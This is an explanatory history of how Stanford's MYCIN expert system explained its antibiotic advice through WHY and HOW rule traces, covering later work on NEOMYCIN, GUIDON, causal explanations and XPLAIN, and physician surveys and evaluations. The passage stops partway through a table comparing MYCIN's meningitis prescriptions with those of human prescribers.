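# How MYCIN explained its reasoning, and what Stanford's work on explanation showed

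## How did MYCIN reach its advice and answer WHY and HOW?

MYCIN was a computer program that advised physicians on which antibiotics to give patients with serious bacterial infections. It was developed in the 1970s by Stanford University's Heuristic Programming Project, an artificial intelligence group that later became the Knowledge Systems Laboratory. Edward Shortliffe wrote the first version for his doctoral dissertation. He worked with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, who supplied medical knowledge. Randall Davis, Carli Scott and William Clancey later built much of MYCIN's explanation system.

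MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field using knowledge from human specialists. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) describe a typical case, in which a cardiology patient develops an infection after heart surgery and the attending physician is not an expert in infections. A specimen may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but positive identification takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and the physician often has to decide on treatment before then. In the paper's sample consultation, MYCIN asked the physician 48 numbered questions, listed six possible identities for a single organism, and recommended two drugs that together covered all six.

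MYCIN stored the specialists' knowledge as IF-THEN rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The designers wanted users to be able to ask for reasons, partly because they expected physicians to reject a program that couldn't give any. A physician could type WHY instead of answering one of MYCIN's questions, type HOW to learn where a conclusion had come from, or ask questions in ordinary English. In 1975 the programs that handled these requests took up half as much memory as the consultation program.

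### From a rule to a sentence

A rule had a premise of one or more clauses, and one or more conclusions. The clauses referred to parameters, the properties that MYCIN tried to find out, such as an organism's identity or the site of a culture. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the example of Rule 009, which infers a bacterium's type from its shape and its reaction to a standard laboratory stain.

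| Part of Rule 009 | LISP code | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Premise, clause 1 | `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| Premise, clause 2 | `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
| Conclusion | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

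A coccus is a round bacterium. `CNTXT` stands for the object under consideration, here an organism, and the `$AND` function joins the two clauses. The 800 represents the rule's certainty factor of .8, on a scale from -1 to 1 that measures how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion.

The program assembled the sentences in the right-hand column from fragments of English. Each parameter and each function had a fragment with gaps, which the translation routines filled with the translations of the function's arguments. For example, the fragment for identity was "the identity of" followed by an asterisk, which the program replaced with the name of the object. The program also chose the phrase "strongly suggestive" according to a numerical factor. Shortliffe writes in *Details of the Consultation System* that a factor of .8 or more produced "strongly suggestive", a factor between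 .4 and .8 produced "suggestive", and anything lower produced "weakly suggestive".

A second device, the template, specified what each position in an expression meant. The template for `CONCLUDE` lists, in order, an object, a parameter, a value, the certainty of the premise and the certainty factor of the rule. To find every rule that might identify an organism as Neisseria, a routine could go through the rules that conclude an identity and use the template to keep those with `NEISSERIA` in the value position. All the rules drew on a library of only 60 such building blocks, so a specialist could add a rule made from existing blocks and the program could translate and search it with no further work.

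MYCIN applied a rule by running its LISP code. `SAME` looked up what the program had stored about the organism and returned the certainty factor of the matching value. `$AND` kept the lowest factor among the clauses as the tally, and abandoned the rule as soon as a clause came out at .2 or less. MYCIN then multiplied the tally by the rule's own factor to get the certainty factor of the conclusion. Shortliffe's example applies a three-clause rule to an organism that is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably rod-shaped (.8) and possibly aerobic (.6). The tally is .6 and the rule's factor is .8, so MYCIN would conclude, with a certainty factor of .48, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

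MYCIN chose which rules to run by backward chaining. It started from a goal, found rules that could settle it, and treated their premises as new goals. Every consultation began with one rule, whose first clause was that some organism requires therapy. A procedure called MONITOR went through the rule's premise clause by clause. When it reached a parameter without a value, it called a second procedure, FINDOUT, which either questioned the physician or fetched every rule that could conclude a value and passed each one back to MONITOR. For laboratory results, FINDOUT asked first and used the rules only if the physician did not know. For matters of judgment, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried the rules first.

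This arrangement made explanation much easier than in most programs of the time. Apart from some standard opening questions, MYCIN asked for a fact only when a particular rule needed it, so it always had a true answer to "why do you want to know?"

### From RULE to WHY and HOW

WHY began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command named RULE, which displayed the LISP code of the rule under consideration. At their weekly meetings, the researchers saw that an English version of the rule would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician, so they wrote routines to translate the rules. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, RULE was still the program's only means of explanation. A physician could see which rule had prompted a question but not what had led the program to that rule.

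Davis removed this limit in his thesis work on TEIRESIAS, a program that explained MYCIN's behavior and helped specialists find and repair faults in its rules. He turned RULE into WHY, added HOW, and introduced the history tree, a record that MYCIN built as it ran. Each node in the tree represented a goal and listed the questions MYCIN asked and the rules it tried in pursuit of that goal, including whether each rule succeeded and why any failed. If a rule needed another fact, the goal of finding that fact was placed below the node that held the rule.

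Scott and colleagues print part of such a tree. At the top is the identity of ORGANISM-1, for which Rule 009 failed and Rule 003 succeeded. Below it hangs the organism's category, which Rule 003 needed, and below that the question whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, which Rule 037 needed. (The printed tree blames Rule 009's failure on clause 1, the gram stain. In the dialogue that goes with it the organism is a gram-negative rod, so clause 2, the shape, looks like the real culprit.)

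When a physician typed WHY, the program went through these steps:

1. It restated the question in full, because a bare "why" has several possible meanings and the program had no means of telling them apart.
2. It found the rule that needed the answer, and the higher goal that this rule served.
3. It printed the higher goal.
4. It compared the rule's clauses with the facts on record, and printed those already established separately from those still open.
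5. It printed the conclusion that bore on the higher goal, then any other conclusions of the same rule, then the rule's number.

Typing WHY again repeated the procedure one level up the tree. HOW moved down the tree to the rules or the physician's own answers that a clause was based on.

In the dialogue that Scott and colleagues print, question 15 is whether the patient's illness with ORGANISM-1 is a hospital-acquired infection. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and sets out Rule 037. Three of the rule's clauses already hold: the organism is gram-negative, it is a rod, and it is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the remaining clause also holds, that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae.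 The program adds at the end, under the word "also", that the same rule gives weak evidence (.1) for a different bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

If the user types WHY a second time, MYCIN explains why it needs the organism's category. It uses the category in Rule 003 to determine the organism's identity. One clause of that rule already holds because the blood culture came from a sterile source. The remaining clause requires the organism to match at least one known member of its category in its need for air and in how its cells group together. Any member that matches becomes a candidate with a certainty factor of .9.

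Every line of these answers has a number, so the physician can ask about a specific line. HOW 1.3 refers to the clause that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic, and that it therefore took facultative as established. HOW 1.1 refers to the gram stain, which the physician supplied directly, so MYCIN replies "You said so" and cites question 11.

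HOW also worked for clauses that MYCIN had not yet settled. Van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that the program retrieved the rules the interpreter would select to settle the clause, then examined their premises and conclusions to leave out the irrelevant ones. A single answer could therefore cover a rule in use, a rule that had already succeeded and a rule that MYCIN had not yet tried.

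Davis's chapter *Explanation* (1980) also deals with long chains of reasoning, in which many steps are trivial to a physician. He let the user type a number after WHY. The program treated the distance from the current goal to the top of the tree as 10, so WHY 4 climbed about four-tenths of the way and combined the steps into one answer. It measured the distance across each rule as -log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a factor of 1, so its distance is zero, while the distance for a rule with a factor of .2 is about fifteen times that for a rule with a factor of .9. Davis conceded that this measure had no theoretical justification, and it also ignored what the particular user already knew. He offered it as a way to adjust the level of detail.

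### Questions in ordinary English

WHY and HOW made up what the group called the reasoning status checker, which explained the state of the program's reasoning during a consultation. A second component, the general question answerer, took typed English questions during and after a session. Shortliffe had written an early version for his dissertation, and Scott expanded it with Clancey's help. They relied on the small and rather unambiguous vocabulary of infectious disease and did not try to solve the problem of language understanding.

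The program first reduced each word to a standard form, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words. It then compared the result with about 50 patterns to decide what type of question it had. If the question contained a name such as ORGANISM-1, the program treated it as a question about the current patient; otherwise, it treated it as a question about its general knowledge. Next it scored the remaining words for the parameters they suggested. Finally it passed the question to a "specialist", a routine that could answer only one type of question. When asked under what conditions it decides that an organism is a contaminant, the program listed ten rules by number and offered to print any of them.

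Some of the most useful specialists handled questions about what had not happened. In one session, the physician asks why the program ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1. The specialist searches for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus and finds only Rule 033. The history tree shows that MYCIN never tried this rule because clause 2, which requires the organism to be a coccus, was already known to be false. If the physician then asks why the organism is not a coccus, the answer is that it is definitely a rod, which excludes the other shapes. In another case, the program had skipped Rule 112 because using it would have made the reasoning circular. On request, it printed the circle: the organism's identity depended on a comparison with earlier organisms, which depended on aerobicity, which depended on the category, which depended, through Rule 112, on the identity.

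When the physician asks how the program knows that ORGANISM-1 is *E. coli*, the answer lists three rules with running totals: .47 after Rule 021, .55 after Rule 084 and .74 after Rule 003. For two positive certainty factors the total is

x + y(1 - x)

where x is the total so far and y is the new rule's contribution. Each piece of evidence closes a fraction y of the gap that remains between the current total and complete certainty. The printed answer gives only the totals, but a reader can work backward to the contributions. Rule 084 supplied (.55 - .47) / (1 - .47), or about .15, and Rule 003 supplied (.74 - .55) / (1 - .55), or about .42.

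Rule 021's contribution is less clear. According to the same answer, the physician had earlier suggested *E. coli* with a factor of .3. If the .47 already includes that suggestion, Rule 021 added only about .24.

The .74 should not be read as a probability. In the same set of examples, the program gives bacteroides, a rival identity for the same organism, a factor of .7. Shortliffe states that the factors for mutually exclusive values of a parameter cannot add up to more than 1. He lists an organism's identity among such parameters, yet these two factors alone add up to 1.44.

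### Where the answers were faithful and where they stopped

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the output. MYCIN's answers about its rules were nearly faithful by construction. The interpreter ran the same LISP expression that the translation routines turned into English, so a specialist who edited a rule changed both the program's behavior and its explanation. The interpreter also built the history tree as it worked, so MYCIN didn't have to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. Davis put accuracy first among his design goals, ahead of comprehensibility and ease of use. He reports being tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behavior was unimpressive, but he resisted because a flattering account would not have helped find errors.

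The program could read its rules, but Scott and colleagues did not try to have it read the interpreter, the code that selected and ran them. Instead, programmers wrote their understanding of the relevant part of that code into each specialist. The specialist for "why not" questions, for example, contained what its programmer knew about the ways a rule can fail. *Explanation* notes that almost any change to the way MYCIN selected and ran rules called for a matching change in the explanation routines. If nobody updated the routines, they could go on describing a mechanism that no longer existed, though the design would still keep their answers about the rules accurate.

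WHY had no rule to display when a physician used it on one of MYCIN's standard opening questions. Physicians disliked it when basic facts came up late, so MYCIN asked for these as soon as it created a new culture or organism, before any rule had called for them. Davis wrote a separate response for such cases. If a physician typed WHY when asked for the site of a culture, the program replied that the site was one of two standard attributes of a culture, then named some later uses for it, ranked by the number of rules that mentioned it. This was accurate, but someone had to notice that an explanation was missing and add it by hand. Even when WHY could display a rule, the answer did not include the medical reason for believing the rule or the plan behind the order of the questions.

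The largest gap in MYCIN's explanations concerned its choice of drugs. MYCIN made that choice with an algorithm in LISP code, outside the rules, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* records that the explanation system could not at the time justify a therapy as it could a diagnosis. A physician could learn in detail why the program suspected *E. coli*, but much less about why it recommended gentamicin. In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey writes that repeated patches had made the original code's logic too confusing to explain easily, and that the group decided to start over.

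Clancey's new algorithm first ranked the drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices. It then proposed combinations in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then one first and one second, and so on. Each proposal had to cover all the most likely organisms, avoid two drugs of the same class, and suit the patient's age, allergies and other circumstances. The first proposal to meet these conditions became the recommendation. The algorithm recorded each decision for or against a drug, and a separate program retrieved these records to answer questions. When asked why MYCIN had chosen chloramphenicol for *E. coli*, the program gave four reasons: the drug was a treatment of choice for *E. coli* in meningitis, the organism was sensitive to it, there were no contraindications, and it was part of the recommendation that covered all the likely organisms with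 the fewest drugs. A physician could also enter a preferred prescription and see it compared with MYCIN's.

These answers, too, drew on decisions the program had actually made, though Clancey changed their order for clarity. The algorithm proposed a combination of drugs and then tested it, but the printed explanation gives the tests first.

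## What could a trace of rules not explain?

WHY and HOW produced rule traces, explanations that show the rules a program has used or is trying to use. Their limits became clear when Clancey tried to teach with them. His tutoring program GUIDON, running by early 1979, used MYCIN's rules and about 200 tutoring rules to discuss cases with medical students. Specialists had supplied the medical rules and MYCIN could already put them into English, so in theory students could learn from them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) writes that he was surprised by how little the explanations could do for a student. This was his judgement as GUIDON's builder, and he reports no test of what students learned.

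Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, prints the exchange that changed his mind. A student suggests that Neisseria is causing an infection and gives the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for Neisseria. Yet MYCIN had a rule that listed Neisseria as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet resolved some of the rule's other clauses, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave.

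GUIDON couldn't simply have picked out the age clause and given the student credit for it, because age serves different purposes in different rules. Another rule links pneumococcus to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic, but its age clause only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The rule language didn't distinguish clauses that were evidence from clauses that prevented unnecessary questions.

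MYCIN's developers got more out of the same explanations. Clancey (2019) recalled in a conference talk that the developers used them daily to refine the program's disease and diagnostic models. But they were using the explanations to find faults in rules, which is different from learning why a rule is right.

### Why a rule is correct

One of MYCIN's simplest rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8 (Clancey's later papers give the age as 7). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay about this rule in April 1975, three months after he joined the project. He understood all the words in the rule but could not see why it was correct.

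The rule leaves out a chain of reasons. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth, the deposits permanently discolor the teeth, and people do not want discolored teeth. A physician who knows this can tell when to break the rule. If the infection could kill the child and tetracycline is the only drug available, stained teeth are the lesser harm. The rule alone doesn't show how serious the harm would be, so a physician who sees only the rule can't make this judgment.

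Deciding how much of the chain a program should print is harder. Each step depends on more detailed steps, and the tetracycline chain soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it connects to a pattern they already know. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic are unwanted changes in the body, so "it discolors the teeth" is usually enough. An explanation can help a student remember a rule even if it is false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose", an account that biologists have since discredited.

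Clancey found four kinds of justification behind MYCIN's rules:

- **Identification:** the rule classifies something by its properties. A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may belong to the genus Bacteroides (.6).
- **Cause:** a causal argument connects the premise to the conclusion, as in the tetracycline rule.
- **World fact:** the rule relies on common knowledge. A male patient is not pregnant.
- **Domain fact:** the rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient takes a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient has not received it adequately.

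A program can explain most of these rules by stating the property, fact or definition behind them. Causal rules need more explanation, partly because their certainty factors combined how strongly the evidence pointed to an organism with how important it was to consider that organism when choosing drugs. The trace could therefore print .4 without showing whether the organism was fairly likely, or less likely but dangerous to leave untreated.

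### Why one question came before another

Rule 543, the steroids rule, has four clauses: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN worked through the rule's clauses in order, so it determined whether the patient had meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial. This plan is sensible because it goes from a general disease to its subtypes. But whoever wrote the rule recorded the plan only by putting one clause above the other. Logically, clauses joined by "and" can stand in any order. WHY could show that both clauses held, but not why MYCIN had taken them in that order.

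The order of the rules often had no reason behind it. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers followed the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was an alcoholic, whether the meningitis began in hospital, whether there were signs of a throat infection, whether there were signs of an ear infection, and then whether the patient had had their spleen removed. The questions about alcohol and the spleen both concern pneumococcus, while the three in between concern a different bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*. A physician would probably have kept the related questions together. MYCIN asked about the spleen at that point only because someone had entered that rule after the others.

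Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds, which the steroids rule illustrates:

| Kind of knowledge | What it is | In the case of Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The causal or factual reasons why a rule is correct | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |
| Strategic | The plan that decides which hypothesis or question comes first | Look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses |
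| Structural | The categories that let a plan refer to particular rules | Steroids belong to the medications that weaken a patient's defenses; the three bacteria are gram-negative rods, an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis |

The plan in the middle row doesn't mention steroids or meningitis. The categories in the last row connect it to Rule 543 and could connect it to other rules in the same way. Without them, a programmer has to write the plan again for each disease. Davis had already given MYCIN metarules, which are rules for ordering other rules, but they had this weakness. For a pelvic abscess, one metarule put rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The principle was to consider common causes first, but the metarule didn't include it, so MYCIN could not explain it.

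### Why not write causal rules?

Clancey considered rewriting the rules to include the causal steps, which the trace would then display. He objected that experts do not usually diagnose by following the causal model.

If the rules traced an organism's path through the body, a program that chained backward through them would try to establish where the organism had entered. Physicians often can't observe this and infer it from the diagnosis. In meningitis, they consider many possible organisms and rely on weak associations between those organisms and the patient's data. Reasoning from causes in every ordinary case would be slow, and physicians turn to it when something looks odd or when they want to check a diagnosis they have already made. For instance, *Streptococcus viridans* normally lives in the mouth, so a physician who finds it in the heart may ask about recent dental work.

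Clancey's evidence came from working with physicians, not from a controlled study. When he asked them to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had just taken. Each rule was therefore unlikely to be a shortened record of conscious causal reasoning. But causes still matter when the usual associations fail, as they did when Coccidioides meningitis, a fungal disease of California's San Joaquin Valley, appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Unusual winds had carried the organism there, and finding that explanation required an understanding of how the disease spreads.

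Clancey's solution was to state strategy and structure separately from the rules, and to store support knowledge alongside the rules even though it partly repeated them. An explanation drawn from this support knowledge can be true of the disease but unfaithful to the program's reasoning, because it may describe nothing that the program did.

Clancey tried the idea on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. His program restated each rule's evidence as a step in the course of an infection, in which the organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to pneumococcus, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that pneumococcus is common in the mouth and throat and travels in the blood from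 the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

### NEOMYCIN and the plan behind a question

Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stated the diagnostic strategy explicitly. They took as their model Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. In the group's recordings, Beckett's advice to students often named no disease. He told them to ask general questions early and to consider all the important possibilities before narrowing the search.

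The group expressed this kind of advice as tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and metarules, which were methods for carrying them out. By 1983 there were 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentioned medicine. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) shows how this changed the answer to WHY. When a user asked MYCIN why it wanted to know whether a patient named Mary lived in a crowded environment, it answered with Rule 533, which links crowding to one species of Neisseria. When NEOMYCIN asked whether Mary had been in hospital recently and the user typed WHY, it replied that it was trying to round out the diagnostic information by looking generally into her medical history, and that it still had general questions that could help with the diagnosis.

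The program could also explain a general task using the details of the case. It asked about fever and about a past biopsy for the same reason, to test a hypothesis. It explained that it asked about fever because fever is strongly associated with infection, and about the biopsy because a certain finding would make tuberculosis more likely.

NEOMYCIN ran the same metarules that it explained, so these answers were faithful, as MYCIN's answers about its rules had been. The explanations had gaps wherever the programmers had left some control in ordinary code. Hasling and colleagues therefore turned two more of MYCIN's functions, one for acquiring data and one for applying rules, into tasks. This made the explanations more accurate, but they now included steps that were uninformative to most users, such as applying a rule. A later version left out such steps and mentioned a task mainly when it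 shifted the program's focus to a new finding or hypothesis.

The conversion took many hours with the original rule authors, who had to help work out what each clause was for. NEOMYCIN still could not justify its metarules or explain their order, and it had no support knowledge for its medical rules. Clancey later found that its metarules, too, used terms inconsistently. Two variables could both stand for a hypothesis, but nothing in the program recorded this.

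In their only sentence about user trials, Hasling and colleagues report that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. They don't say how many people took part or what the participants did. The finding is awkward for a program meant for teaching, because students are the users most likely to lack those concepts.

### Fitting a causal explanation to the listener

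Wallis and Shortliffe worked on support knowledge in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982). Their prototype stored causes and effects in a network and chose which steps to mention according to the user's expertise, rated from 1 to 10. The network's builder gave each concept numerical ratings for complexity and importance.

If the user's expertise is E, the program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between E and E + 2. A request for more detail raises the upper limit by 2. The program always mentions the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance is at least E + 2.

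Their example explains how overactive parathyroid glands (hyperparathyroidism) lead to kidney stones. At expertise level 3, the user asks about the whole causal chain and then for more detail. At level 7, the user asks only how the overactive glands lead to bone breakdown.

| Step in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
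| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Raised cyclic AMP, a signaling molecule | 9 | 1 | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned |
| More active osteoclasts, cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | Omitted | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not in question |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | Omitted | Mentioned | Not in question |
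| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | Omitted | Omitted | Not in question |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not in question |

The first answer is therefore very short: the overactive glands cause high blood calcium, which causes the stones. The expert's answer adds the cell biology that links the glands to the bone.

The results depend heavily on the numbers. Wallis and Shortliffe also show the answer about the whole chain at expertise 6, which includes high blood calcium only because its importance of 8 just meets the threshold. By the same formula, the threshold at expertise 7 would be 9, and the program would go from osteoclasts to urinary calcium without mentioning the blood calcium that connects them.

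The program could also use the network to explain some of the uncertainty in a rule, where MYCIN would have printed only a certainty factor. For example, bilirubin compounds in the amniotic fluid suggest that a fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. When asked why, the program described how the breakdown produces the compounds. It added that inferring the breakdown from the compounds is less certain, because the mother's blood in the fluid could have the same effect.

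Wallis and Shortliffe's program was a small prototype without an English interface, and the published dialogues are tidied versions of more restricted commands. Someone had to set the complexity and importance of every concept by hand. Where the network's builder decided not to spell out a mechanism, the program printed prepared text. They report no test with users.

### XPLAIN and the reasons for writing a program

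At MIT, William Swartout started from a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. An earlier version explained itself by translating its code into English. It could report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when a patient's blood calcium was high, but could not explain why high calcium called for a lower dose. Some of the steps it listed were only record-keeping. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compares this to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. The programmer had known the reasons, but the code did not need to include them to work.

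Swartout's system, XPLAIN, kept the reasons by having a second program, the Writer, write the advisor. The Writer drew on a model of causes and effects in the body and a set of general principles for treatment. One principle was to reduce the dose if a patient has a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. The Writer searched the causal model and found two such findings for digitalis, high calcium and low potassium. It wrote code to check for each and saved the steps that led from the general goal to the code.

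When a user asks why the new advisor needs the patient's potassium level, the program replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Digitalis has the same effect, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the user then asks about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer and points out the similarity to potassium.

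The Writer had used this causal argument to produce the advisor's code, so XPLAIN's justification was a record of why the code existed, even though the advisor did not go through the argument each time it calculated a dose. Stored support knowledge is not a record of how a rule came about, because someone adds it after the rule is finished.

Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. But myxedema did not meet the conditions that the Writer's principle set for such factors. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that, according to the medical literature, myxedema instead slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, which lets the drug build up. The correction therefore belonged in another part of the program.

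XPLAIN needed a causal model and a set of principles detailed enough to generate a program. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis advisor, but some parts were missing, including the routines for judging whether the patient had improved. XPLAIN also could not explain the conditions attached to its principles, including the one that had caught the myxedema error.

Swartout held informal trials in 1979, but with the old advisor. Medical students and fellows asked questions aloud as they used it, and he answered them himself. Some wanted to know the program's method, and some wanted a justification. Others didn't understand the program's questions. One wondered whether kidney function could be "stable" if it was stable but abnormal. XPLAIN dealt with methods and justifications but not with confusion over terms. Neither paper reports testing XPLAIN's explanations on users.

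### Were the rules what an expert knows?

As a young researcher, Clancey labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". Much of the group's work, including his own, had been based on the belief that knowledge sat in experts' heads, that engineers copied it into rules without adding anything, and that explanations passed it on to users who lacked it. He now criticized this view, holding that the engineers had been building new models of medicine and that physicians who used the program already had knowledge of their own.

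He still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he changed his view of support knowledge. He had originally seen it as an objective record of why a rule was correct. He came to think that people can argue for or against a rule in any number of ways as circumstances change, and that it would be more useful to record what had gone wrong with the previous version in practice.

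This criticism applies to the repairs as well as to MYCIN. NEOMYCIN could show a student its classification of diseases and how the program searched it. Clancey now also wanted the student to learn why physicians classify diseases at all, what the classification glosses over, and how experts settle disagreements about it. None of that was in the program, so a better trace could not have shown it.

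Clancey writes that if he had thought this way in 1975, he would have taken MYCIN to the medical school before building GUIDON. He would have shown students some cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenged them to find cases in the clinic that it could not handle and to explain why.

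## Did physicians need explanations before they would accept a program's advice?

A 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry of MIT strengthened the Stanford group's belief that physicians would reject a program that could not give its reasons. Gorry's group had built a program that advised on sudden kidney failure using decision analysis, a method that weighs the probability of each outcome against its value. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought decision analysis alone was not enough to build a useful assistant for clinicians. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* quotes him as saying that a program must "explain the reasons for its actions" in terms a physician can understand.

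Gorry was writing about experts who would use a program and improve it directly. They would need to see the facts and the steps of a deduction to correct them. The Stanford group extended this requirement to physicians who only wanted advice, although a physician can follow good advice without knowing how a program produced it. The group found the extension intuitive and did not test it at the time.

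By 1984 they gave five overlapping reasons for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users had to understand the program's knowledge to maintain it and use it well, and builders also had to find its faults. Users who learned something from a consultation would be more likely to come back. If they had seen the program reason sensibly on a few test cases, they would be more willing to trust it on new ones. Physicians also sometimes needed persuading that a particular recommendation was right, because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do to patients.

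The argument from responsibility is about what physicians ought to understand, so it would hold even if every physician were happy to follow unexplained advice. In 1980 the group began to collect evidence on whether physicians would in fact refuse such advice.

### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a two-day Stanford tutorial on computer programs that advise physicians. The other 61 replied to a mailing sent to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians from the surrounding area. (A footnote in the group's 1984 book gives the total as 200, which is wrong.) The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should do, from -2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. These are nine of them:

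| A consultation program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | .99 |
| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | .85 |
| Display common sense | .75 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | .35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | -.25 |
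| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | -.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | -.80 |

Physicians ranked explanation first among the 15 capabilities they rated. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

The ratings don't support that conclusion. Both statements about accuracy concerned whether a program should never be wrong. A physician could dismiss that standard as impossible and still care most about accuracy. No statement described a program that is right as often as a specialist, so nobody had to weigh explanation against the accuracy a physician might reasonably expect. The questionnaire also didn't cover what physicians would do if offered an accurate program that gave no reasons.

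The sample was also narrow. Almost all the tutorial registrants were academics or had academic ties, and they had chosen to spend two days hearing about such programs. Most of the physicians contacted by mail did not reply. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to the country's physicians, although they write elsewhere that they see no reason to expect a national survey to give very different results. Self-selection is less of a worry because subgroups of physicians differed in how they expected computers to affect medicine, but not in what they demanded of a program.

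Half of the registrants filled in the questionnaire again after the tutorial, where the speakers were researchers building consultation programs. The average demand rating rose from .44 to .72, though the order of the demands stayed the same. The tutorial also drew 29 people who worked in medical research or medical computing but were not physicians. They rated explanation at 1.78, higher than did the physicians the programs were meant to serve.

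### MYCIN's good advice

MYCIN could explain itself, and there was good evidence that its advice was sound. In two early evaluations, specialists approved about 75% of its advice on blood infections. The group had hoped for 90%, but they had not measured how well human experts would score. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, one of them objected that a computer could not sense how sick a patient was.

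Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN prescribed drugs for each case from a written summary. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

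Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. The prescriptions were in random order and in a standard format. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
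|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
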